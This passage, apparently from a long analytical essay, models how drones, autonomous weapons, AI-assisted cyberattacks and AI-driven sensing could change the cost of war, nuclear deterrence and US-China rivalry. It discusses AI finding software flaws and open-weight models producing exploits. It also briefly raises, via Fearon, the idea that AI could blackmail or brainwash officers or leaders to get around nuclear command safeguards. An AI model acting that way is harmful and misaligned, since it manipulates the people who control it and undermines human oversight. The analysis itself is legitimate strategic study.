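A large fall in weapon prices may barely change c. Suppose a war costs each side 3 units, of which 1 is for 20 operations at 0.05 each and 2 are for the enemy's retaliation and other damage. If weapons make up half the cost of an operation and their price halves, an operation costs 0.0375 and c falls to 2.75. With its relative gain of 2, A attacks only if c is below 2, so it still keeps the peace. It would do so even if operations cost nothing, because c would only fall to 2.

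Cheap weapons can also raise c. If both sides respond to lower prices by carrying out twice as many operations, the operations cost 1.5 in total and c rises to 3.5. B can buy the cheap weapons too, which will probably make its retaliation more damaging. Cheaper weapons therefore lower c substantially only if retaliation was a small part of c, or if the weapons also shorten the war. Bressler and colleagues associate offensive advantage with quicker and less costly wars, but a weapon can be cheap without favouring the attacker.

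### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has bought drones on a scale that is possible only because they are cheap. In October 2026 its defence ministry said that its drone orders were running at 5.5 times their level a year earlier, while deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

These drones have inflicted heavy losses on Russia, causing 302,000 casualties between the start of 2026 and late October, or about 1,000 a day, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The pace may have been rising. Taradiuk (2026) reports in *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces recorded 2,699 Russian soldiers killed or wounded in the first five days of October, 40 percent more than in the same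 days of September. These are Ukrainian counts, and Ukraine has an interest in high numbers, but even half the 2026 total would be 151,000 casualties.

The relevant value of c is the cost a government expects before it attacks. Any government planning an invasion can now look at these figures, which should make it more cautious if the other side also has drones.

Drones have not made territory easy to retake. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces had retaken more than 1,200 square kilometres in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine’s Top General Says*. That is about 0.2 percent of Ukraine's area, in a year when its drones reportedly caused 302,000 casualties. Drapatyi also said that Ukraine's losses had fallen by a quarter in four months, even though its troops were attacking on two fronts (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine's military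 losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*). Machines may have been replacing soldiers in the most dangerous jobs, but better tactics or a weaker enemy could also explain the fall.

The cost of an operation can rise even if the price of the weapon stays the same, as Russia's jet-powered drones show. Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of them in September 2026, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). By 6 December the rate had reached 80 percent, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). Russia therefore had to launch about 2.2 drones for each one that got through at the September rate, and five at the December rate. Assuming the price of the drones didn't change, the cost of a successful strike more than doubled in about ten weeks. Drapatyi, who gave the December figure, still called the remaining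 20 percent "a bloody awful situation for us".

Russia apparently plans to respond by building more drones. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian internal documents showed plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes the drones Ukraine has developed to intercept other drones. Between two rivals at peace, a race like this could make war more attractive by making peace more expensive, as in Powell's guns-and-butter model, even if war itself became no cheaper.

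These figures are good evidence about cheap unmanned weapons but much weaker evidence about AI, because none of them separates drones that a person steers from drones that find their own targets.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Autonomous weapons might lower c even if they were expensive, because a government that sends machines has fewer deaths to explain to its voters. Suppose that the political damage from A's own deaths accounts for 1.2 of its 3 units of cost. If machines did all the fighting, A's cost would fall to 1.8, below the threshold of 2. A would then attack, so B would have to refuse a deal it could safely have signed before.

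Drapatyi's report of falling losses during an offensive fits this argument, while the Russian casualties count against it. Russia's drones have not kept its soldiers out of danger, because Ukraine has drones too and holding ground still takes people. Drones probably reduce losses much more for a state that strikes an opponent unable to hit back. Such a state may find force easier to use, but its victim was already too weak to do it much harm. The war in Ukraine also cannot show whether drones make governments more willing to start wars, since both governments were already fighting when they bought most of theirs.

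A government that loses a drone is also under less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a pilot. It may therefore be more willing to send drones into disputed airspace, and its rival may be less likely to treat a resulting clash as a reason for war. This would make small uses of force less risky for governments without necessarily making a large war more likely.

### When both sides buy more

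AI may matter most by letting both sides do more of what they already do. When military drone swarms were still mostly speculative, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can change as attacker and defender both invest more. Earlier definitions had often treated it as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needed $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, it would need $6 million to beat $2 million. They argued instead that in many kinds of conflict, higher investment first helps the attacker and then the defender.

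Their model of a ground invasion shows why. The border has ten points, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of troops at any of them. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker masses its army at a few points. The attacker loses two units for every defending unit at a point where it breaks through.

If each army has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker puts a full unit at each of two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 units through in total. If each army has 4 units, only 0.8 gets through, and at 5 units nothing does, because the defender now covers the whole border too thickly to leave a weak spot. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border, left a gap that Germany exploited in 1940. Cost was one reason for the gap, so Garfinkel and Dafoe thought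 that France might have done notably better if both countries had twice the resources.

They applied the same reasoning to software flaws that the defender does not know about. If a system contains N flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some at random, the number that only the attacker knows is

A × (N − D) / N

where A and D are the numbers that the attacker and defender find. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker has 16 secret flaws when each side finds 20, and 25 when each finds 50. The number falls back to 16 when each finds 80, and to zero when each finds all 100. Better tools for finding flaws should therefore help attackers at first and defenders eventually. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws for everyone, the defender benefits sooner.

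Missile defence does not follow this pattern. If every incoming missile faces one interceptor that works 80 percent of the time, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and so do 200 out of 1,000. Increasing both sides' numbers helps the attacker as long as the defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe were far from certain, but thought that drones might eventually make this possible, because a defending drone can hover, coordinate with others and attack several targets in turn.

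Ukraine's interception rate improved while Russia was escalating its drone campaign, but this does not settle the matter, because better equipment and practice could explain the improvement just as well as larger numbers. Even if Ukraine kept intercepting 80 percent of drones, twice as many Russian drones would mean twice as many hits. Russia's spending plan makes sense if it expects Ukraine's defences to keep behaving like missile defence.

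### The flood of software flaws

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made attackers faster and more persistent, and had lowered their costs. However, the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, though the NCSC warned that this might not last.

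This lowers the cost of an operation, so an attacker can try many more organisations for the same money, and some of them will have neglected their security. Organisations with good security lose much less from the change.

It is less clear how much attacks have increased overall. In September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of known flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Some AI-assisted attacks may have replaced ones that people would once have carried out by hand.

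The number of known software flaws has grown. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of flaws by 13 November 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). By another count, there were 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws, and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

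At a stable share of 1.4 percent, the number of exploited flaws rises from about 670 for the 2025 total to about 1,400 for the 2026 figure. Google's researchers, who evidently count more narrowly, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the year before. Both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws grew, but discovery probably grew faster, since monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled between January and August.

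The surge is also partly good news, because most of these flaws were presumably in the software already, and cataloguing them gives defenders a chance to fix them. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them, and that attackers had used only about 1 percent of the flaws AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

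### Finding without fixing

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a flaw stops being useful to an attacker once the defender finds it. In practice, someone must also write a fix, and everyone who uses the software must install it. Anthropic, an American AI company, has been searching other people's software for flaws through Project Glasswing. By 9 November 2026 it had 37,966 findings but had marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

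Newer figures look better. By the end of November, Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed repairs for 629 of the flaws, or 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The company says it made far more repairs in its own systems, where it can order its engineers to fix a flaw. Open-source repairs depend on each project's maintainers, who first have to check whether a report is right. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one of Anthropic's tools.

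Repairs also cost money and can go wrong. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. In November, outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies suggested that some hurried repairs were breaking things.

We can add repair to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. If defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find, the number left for the attacker is

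A × (N − fD) / N

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Left for the attacker if defenders fix 12 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 80 | 16 | 72 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

If defenders fix 12 percent of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping the attacker, however good the tools become. Defenders must fix more than half of the flaws they find for the attacker's total to start falling before the two sides have found every flaw. The actual share fixed should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, so the last column is too pessimistic as a forecast. But it suggests that the number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of how well defenders are doing.

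*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) had already raised a related objection, that the later, defensive phase in Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument arrives only if companies invest in defence. A bank might do so, while a small hospital with ageing software might not, even though AI has made both cheaper to attack.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats finding flaws and repairing them as separate investments that a defender makes before the attacker responds. Attacks stop being worthwhile once the speed of discovery multiplied by the speed of repair reaches a threshold. Doubling the speed of discovery while halving the speed of repair leaves the product unchanged, so the defender is no closer to deterring attacks. If the product is below the threshold, the model's formulas imply that this change would double the expected loss, because each flaw would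 stay open twice as long.

A defender's early advantage may also shrink. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI helps the attacker and the defender. Attackers can also use AI to undermine the defender's AI, and the more of it the defender has, the more there is to undermine. This reverses Garfinkel and Dafoe's order, in which the defender gains the advantage late. Which order holds probably depends on whether defensive AI mostly finds and fixes flaws, which stay fixed, or mostly watches for intruders, who can learn to evade it.

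*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that whether and how AI shifts the balance matters more than which side has the advantage. That seems a sensible standard for 2026. The evidence points to a shift towards attackers where security is weak and repairs are slow, though the balance may well shift towards defenders in organisations that can repair their own systems quickly.

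AI tools spread, so defenders have limited time to benefit from early access to them. Anyone can download and run open-weight AI models. The research group Epoch AI found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on its cybersecurity index, about where the leading closed models had been six to seven months before. By October the leading closed models scored 171, though Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Defenders with early access to the best closed models thus have roughly half a year before anyone can download something comparable. If AI models tend to find the same flaws, defenders have that long to repair them before attackers with open-weight models find them too.

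An attack tool can already be very cheap. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that, in a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a widely used web browser for roughly $1,000 each. A state would still have to pay to choose targets, interpret stolen data and deal with the consequences, so this figure is closer to the price of a weapon than to the cost of an operation.

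### What can a cyberattack win?

States already use cyberattacks against countries they would not dare to invade. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed more than 200 incidents affecting the country's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The head of the NCSC named Russia, China and Iran among the hostile states increasingly targeting such systems. A full-scale war with Britain, which has nuclear weapons, could be ruinous for any of them.

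But Britain did not give up any territory or change its alliances because of these incidents. An intruder can steal secrets or interrupt a service, but cannot occupy a province. A stolen design might be worth 0.1, compared with the worked example's prize of 10. That makes an operation costing 0.01 worthwhile but gives no reason to start a war costing 3. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to change the speed and reach of hostile groups' operations much more than their aims.

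Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, exploited four previously unknown flaws and damaged equipment that might otherwise have taken an air strike to reach, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A threat to switch off a rival's power grid might bring concessions, but once the rival knows about the threat, it may find and fix the weakness. Such a threat is therefore harder to use in bargaining than a visible army.

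Frequent harassment could still give a state a reason to care about relative gains. In the worked example, the deal gives B one extra unit. If A used its own gain to improve its hackers, and B then lost 0.05 units a year to their attacks, B's gain would be gone in 20 years. At 0.2 units a year, it would be gone in five. B might then refuse the deal even if it were sure that A would never start a war. Powell's condition would have to apply to cyber operations separately, with their own small costs and prizes.

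Retaliation is more useful here than against an invasion, however. A country that has lost some data or had a power cut can still hit back, as in Fearon's satellite example. Repeated dealings are therefore more likely to keep the peace, provided the victim can tell who attacked it. The incidents in Britain suggest that the threat of retaliation does not stop states from attacking infrastructure, though it may keep some attacks small.

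### Which quantities move

| Technology | Price of a weapon | Cost of a successful operation | Expected cost of a war between well-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | low enough for mass use | low, but rises as defences improve | probably higher, because the defender has them too |
| Autonomous weapons | uncertain | fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk | lower for a side that can avoid retaliation, otherwise uncertain |
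| AI-assisted cyberattacks | lower | lower, mainly against weak security | little changed by cyberattacks alone |

Cyberattacks could matter more for their effect on the odds of winning than for their low cost. If a cyberattack on B's communications at the start of a war gave A a first-strike bonus of five percentage points, A would attack whenever the cost of war, c, was below 2.5, rather than below 2. This 0.5 change is twice the effect of halving weapon prices, which lowered c from 3 to 2.75.

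The 2026 evidence gives no good estimate of such a bonus because it mostly concerns flaws in ordinary software and intrusions into organisations at peace. An opening strike would have to disable military systems at a chosen moment and keep them disabled long enough for other forces to benefit. Drones could give an attacker a similar bonus if they struck before the defender's interceptors were ready, but a defender that has watched the war in Ukraine has good reason to prepare them.

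## Could AI make a major war look winnable?

Cheap drones and hacking tools barely change the expected damage from a war between two nuclear powers, because most of that damage would come from nuclear retaliation. AI could make such a war look much less damaging only by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate.

### Retaliation and the cost of war

A state has a second-strike capability if it could still devastate an attacker after a nuclear attack. It doesn't need to match the attacker's forces. James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that could match people at most important tasks. North Korea has 7 percent of the United States' population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive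 a war with a determined great power. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, and America's huge lead in warheads, tanks and soldiers has not stopped North Korea's weapons programme.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as which side is stronger. A relative gain that only strengthens A's army is therefore worth less against a nuclear-armed rival.

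Now suppose that A in the worked example could try to destroy B's nuclear weapons and take the whole prize of 10, instead of the 5 it gets from peace. The attack costs A 1 unit, and any retaliation costs it another 100, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 4 percent. If B has 100 launchers with one missile each, any surviving launcher would retaliate, and A's success against one launcher doesn't affect its success against the others, A needs about a 99.96 percent chance of destroying each launcher.

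| A's chance of destroying each launcher | Share of surviving missiles that A intercepts | Chance that at least one missile gets through | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 63% | keeps the peace |
| 99% | 80% | 18% | keeps the peace |
| 99.9% | none | 10% | keeps the peace |
| 99.9% | 80% | 2% | attacks |

If retaliation would cost A 1,000 units, A would keep the peace in every row. The last row shows that a leaky missile defence could lead A to choose war if A expected its first strike to be extremely effective, even though the defence would be useless against a full attack.

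The successes would probably not be independent in practice, because a single breakthrough in sensing could expose every launcher and a wrong assumption could ruin the whole attack.

In the earlier examples, a relative gain changed the odds of winning a war but not the cost of fighting it. If A could spend its gain on better sensors and interceptors, the gain would also lower A's cost of war.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in detail that AI could make a major war look winnable. He argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth for the country that leads in AI, while its rivals' costs stay the same.

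### Finding launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers survive by moving. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a satellite last photographed it an hour ago, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If the photograph is only six minutes old, the circle covers about 50 square kilometres. Software can therefore shrink the search area by sorting through images faster than human analysts do.

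In an MIT doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power*, Chang (2021) simulated a nuclear war between the United States and China, focusing on the tracking of mobile launchers. In the simulation, AI reduced the area that the United States would have to destroy with nuclear weapons by a factor of 10 to 100, which was enough for an American first strike to succeed when Chinese forces were at low to medium alert.

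This result depends heavily on the alert level. China would presumably disperse its launchers in a crisis, when an American president would have the most reason to consider an attack. It could also keep more of them dispersed all the time, though this would be expensive and might make accidents more likely. Chang acknowledged that China had countermeasures and predicted greater nuclear tension as a result.

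Even if an attacker tracks a mobile launcher perfectly, the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. Pimpale says that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. By then, a launcher that kept moving could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres, so the attacker would need missiles that can change course or enough warheads to cover the circle. The defender can also use decoys. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard a problem for any computer.

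Submarines are harder to find than launchers. Pimpale proposes searching for them with satellites carrying radar and lasers. Radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and in clear weather lasers might detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. A university article by City St George's suggests that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies, with networks of ships, aircraft and drones locating submarines in real time. In *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, Chen reports an even more pessimistic estimate from a Chinese defence industry study.

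But if each of ten submarines independently had a 5 percent chance of surviving, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one survived. One submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

The oceans also seem unlikely to become transparent soon. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out a signal, offered a real but incremental improvement. He concluded that none of these technologies posed a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise finds that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent.

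Pimpale is writing about the mid-2030s, so he and Sanchez could both be right. But his argument is mainly about cost, and cheaper satellites do not help much if water hides the submarines. A country worried about its submarines could even move some of them inland. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not reach them.

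### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Interceptors have usually cost more than the missiles they stop. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so a rival can easily overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, stopping a missile would be cheaper than building one. The leading country could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as the United States once considered doing, and use them against any of the rival's missiles that survived its first strike.

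This illustration works only if the price falls a hundredfold. The tenfold fall Pimpale predicts would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic given his own figures, which come from two American space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include factory labour and materials, by about 70 to 80 percent.

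Pimpale does expect some further savings, because much of the price of components comes from engineering and testing. A device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He expects larger savings on military products, which involve more paperwork. A much richer country might also be willing to pay more for each interceptor than its rival pays for each missile.

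Fearon replies that the other side could get around the defence by building missiles that change course unpredictably, or by hiding small nuclear devices in the defender's country in advance, perhaps using drug-smuggling routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Pimpale's interceptors only have to stop what is left after a first strike, which is easier than stopping a full attack. But a bomb already hidden near a port would survive the first strike and would not need a missile.

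### Disabling the command system

If A attacked B's command system, it could stop all 100 launchers from firing without having to find any of them. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to disable a country's early-warning system outright, but that AI could help to confuse or delay warnings. As evidence, he cites the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model has found. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres and nuclear weapons unusually fast.

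A government can make this much harder by disconnecting its nuclear command system from outside networks and authenticating orders with codes printed on paper. Fearon adds that disabling a command system would probably give only a temporary advantage, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. He also considers whether AI could get around these precautions by blackmailing or brainwashing the officers in charge or the country's leaders. He has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if AI could do it.

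Interference with command systems seems more likely to start a war by accident than to make one winnable. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may also let them launch sooner or with less authorisation. This would reduce the chance of a successful disarming strike but increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

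### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a state would have a "decisive strategic advantage" if it could disable all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. He says this would come from many expensive efforts carried out together, including satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, rather than from a single superweapon. The state might not have to attack, since a credible threat to win almost any war would give it enormous bargaining power.

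*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but argues that success would still be too uncertain to justify the risk. Fearon's chapter helps explain why. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy. Better simulations would help, but they would still rely on assumptions that only the attack itself could test.

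The leading government would also have to be confident that its advantage would last. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones close together. They also think there would be considerable uncertainty about how large any temporary lead was and how long it would last, which would make dramatic action less attractive. Pimpale's projects would take time to build, and other countries would almost certainly notice tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Even a perfect American strike on China would leave Russia with about 1,800 deployed warheads.

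The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 offers some support for these doubts, since the United States didn't use it to attack the Soviet Union. But the United States had few bombs at first and may have held back because its lead was not yet decisive.

A lead in military AI could still matter in smaller wars. Chang found that American and allied control over advanced AI chips would almost certainly let the United States make better use of autonomous weapons for at least ten years, if such weapons turned out to be decisive. Fearon allows that a state could gain a large advantage in conventional fighting, at least for a while, if it could disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own. But he thinks better targeting would generally favour the defender, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory.

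Contributors to the Perry World House collection disagree about what makes the AI race dangerous, partly because they expect AI to develop at different speeds. Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He fears that competition will lead companies and governments to neglect safety, and that the military situation could change within weeks or months. The Cold War rivals, by contrast, had years to develop ways of avoiding war.

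Sarah Kreps expects artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to take another 15 to 30 years. She sees more danger in a long period when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. If governments can see enough of each other's progress, she would prefer AGI to arrive quickly, because it could help leaders predict how a rival will react. She recognises that a government may not want to reveal its progress if its rival does not. Quick progress without that openness would combine the uncertainty Kreps fears with the speed Brundage fears.

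### When war only looks cheap

Fearon's technical arguments are about what a war would actually cost, but governments act on what they expect it to cost. In Powell's logic, a mistaken belief that war would cost little is therefore enough to revive concerns about relative gains.

In the original worked example, A attacks after the deal if it expects war to cost less than 2. Suppose war would really cost each side 3, but A believes it would cost 1. A attacks expecting 6 units but gets only 4 on average. B gets 4 from the deal and expects 3 units of the prize, less the war's cost of 3, for a total of 4. Signing brought B 6 when war really cost 1, and refusing brings it 8, so A's mistake makes signing even worse for B.

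B may refuse to sign even if it thinks A probably won't make this mistake. Signing brings B 9 if A judges the cost correctly and 4 if A doesn't, so B refuses if it thinks the chance of a mistake is above one fifth. If B overestimates how confident A is, it may refuse a profitable deal even though both governments know that war would be ruinous.

Some Chinese military researchers seem to worry that their country's ability to retaliate is weakening. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies found fears that AI would help the United States find and destroy China's missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

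China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. It has also built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and spread out its forces. Fearon would expect these steps from a country protecting its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, though China might have taken many of them without AI. The studies are better evidence of what Chinese researchers fear than of what China's leaders believe. They also don't show that American leaders think a disarming strike would work.

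Rivals may find it unusually hard to correct mistaken beliefs about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about the balance of power. This uncertainty should make the leading state cautious, but it can also frighten its rival. In the nuclear version of the worked example, A needs to be more than 96 percent sure of avoiding retaliation before it attacks. B may worry even if it thinks A's chance of avoiding retaliation is much lower, because it doesn't know how careful A will be.

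Karl Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI if its rival feels insecure. He admits that governments have limited influence over this, since AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment.

Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a first strike just because it seemed more promising than before. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Even a modest improvement in first-strike weapons could then make waiting seem more dangerous.

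### Attacking before the rival pulls ahead

A state that expects a rival to gain decisive superiority may consider attacking while it still has a chance. Mueller calls this a preventive attack, in which a state chooses to fight now rather than later on worse terms. He calls an attack pre-emptive when the state is trying to strike just before the enemy does. Brundage uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival's AI programme, which Mueller would call preventive.

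Suppose that A and B are equally strong and each hold 5 units of a prize of 10, but B believes that A's AI programme, if it succeeds, will make A so powerful that B will be left with 1 unit. If B attacks now, it can expect 5 units minus the cost of war. If B is certain that the programme will succeed, it attacks if war costs less than 4 units. If B thinks the chance of success is 50 percent, waiting is worth 3 units on average, so it attacks only if war costs less than 2.

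A nuclear war costing 100 units would make no sense for B, even if B were certain to fall behind, but sabotage might. Suppose sabotage cost 0.5 units, including the expected cost of A's response, and had an even chance of stopping A's programme. If A's chance of success were 50 percent, sabotage would save B an average of 1 unit, so B would go ahead.

Mueller similarly argues that large attacks are easier to deter than small ones. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, and might use hacking, sabotage or assassination instead of missiles. The victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. But a small, secret attack may achieve little, especially against an AI sector as large and varied as America's. Crippling that sector would take an attack too large to hide, which could lead to nuclear war.

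Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only early on, before the leading country has trained sufficiently capable AI, so B would have to act when it had the least evidence that A's lead would be decisive. Mueller notes that strategic desperation has led states into disastrous wars, as it did Japan in 1941. But he also thinks China may not want to attack American AI projects, because it could let the United States develop the technology and then try to use it better.

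Refusing an unequal deal is a much milder response to the same commitment problem than attacking. In the original example, B gives up one unit of absolute gain by refusing, and both states stay at peace. B can also change its mind about a deal later, which it can't do after an attack. But refusal works only because A's advantage would come from the deal. If A's advantage comes from its own laboratories, B may have nothing to refuse. The leading state can refuse to sell its rival useful technology, as the West did during the Cold War, but a state that is behind usually cannot slow the leader this way.

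A cannot reassure B just by promising not to exploit its lead. Mueller discusses deliberately leaving AI facilities vulnerable, so that a rival could punish the leading state if it broke its word. This would serve the same purpose as the court-enforced fine in the worked example. However, the American facilities belong to several private companies, and making them easier to attack could tempt a rival to attack them.

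## Are the gains from AI convertible? The United States and China, 2022 to 2026

An American lead in AI gives China reason to worry about relative gains only if the United States could turn the lead into military strength before China caught up, and then profit from using that strength. The size of the lead depends on whether one measures it by models or by chips.

### How long is the lead?

The gap between American and Chinese models is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found a longer gap, six to seven months, in cybersecurity. Neither figure exactly measures one government's lead over the other, because companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased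 models and the American armed forces can download Kimi too.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. This estimate compares only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller than 14 to 1. Still, an army with an equally good model but far fewer chips can run fewer copies of it, and so can search fewer satellite images in an hour.

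Armed forces take years to absorb anything new, but if the rival is equally slow, this only postpones the advantage of a three-month lead in models. The leader's head start in weapons is its lead in models, plus the time its rival needs to turn a model into a weapon, minus the time the leader needs to do the same. The following figures are invented.

| American lead in models (months) | Time American forces need | Time Chinese forces need | Who has the weapon first |
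|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 24 | United States, by 3 months |
| 3 | 24 | 36 | United States, by 15 months |
| 3 | 24 | 18 | China, by 3 months |
| 12 | 24 | 18 | United States, by 6 months |

When one country has only a short lead in AI models, how well each army uses them matters more than the lead. Britain first sent tanks into battle in 1916. By 1940 Germany had learned to use them in fast divisions with radios and air support, and that year it beat France and Britain, although together they had more tanks.

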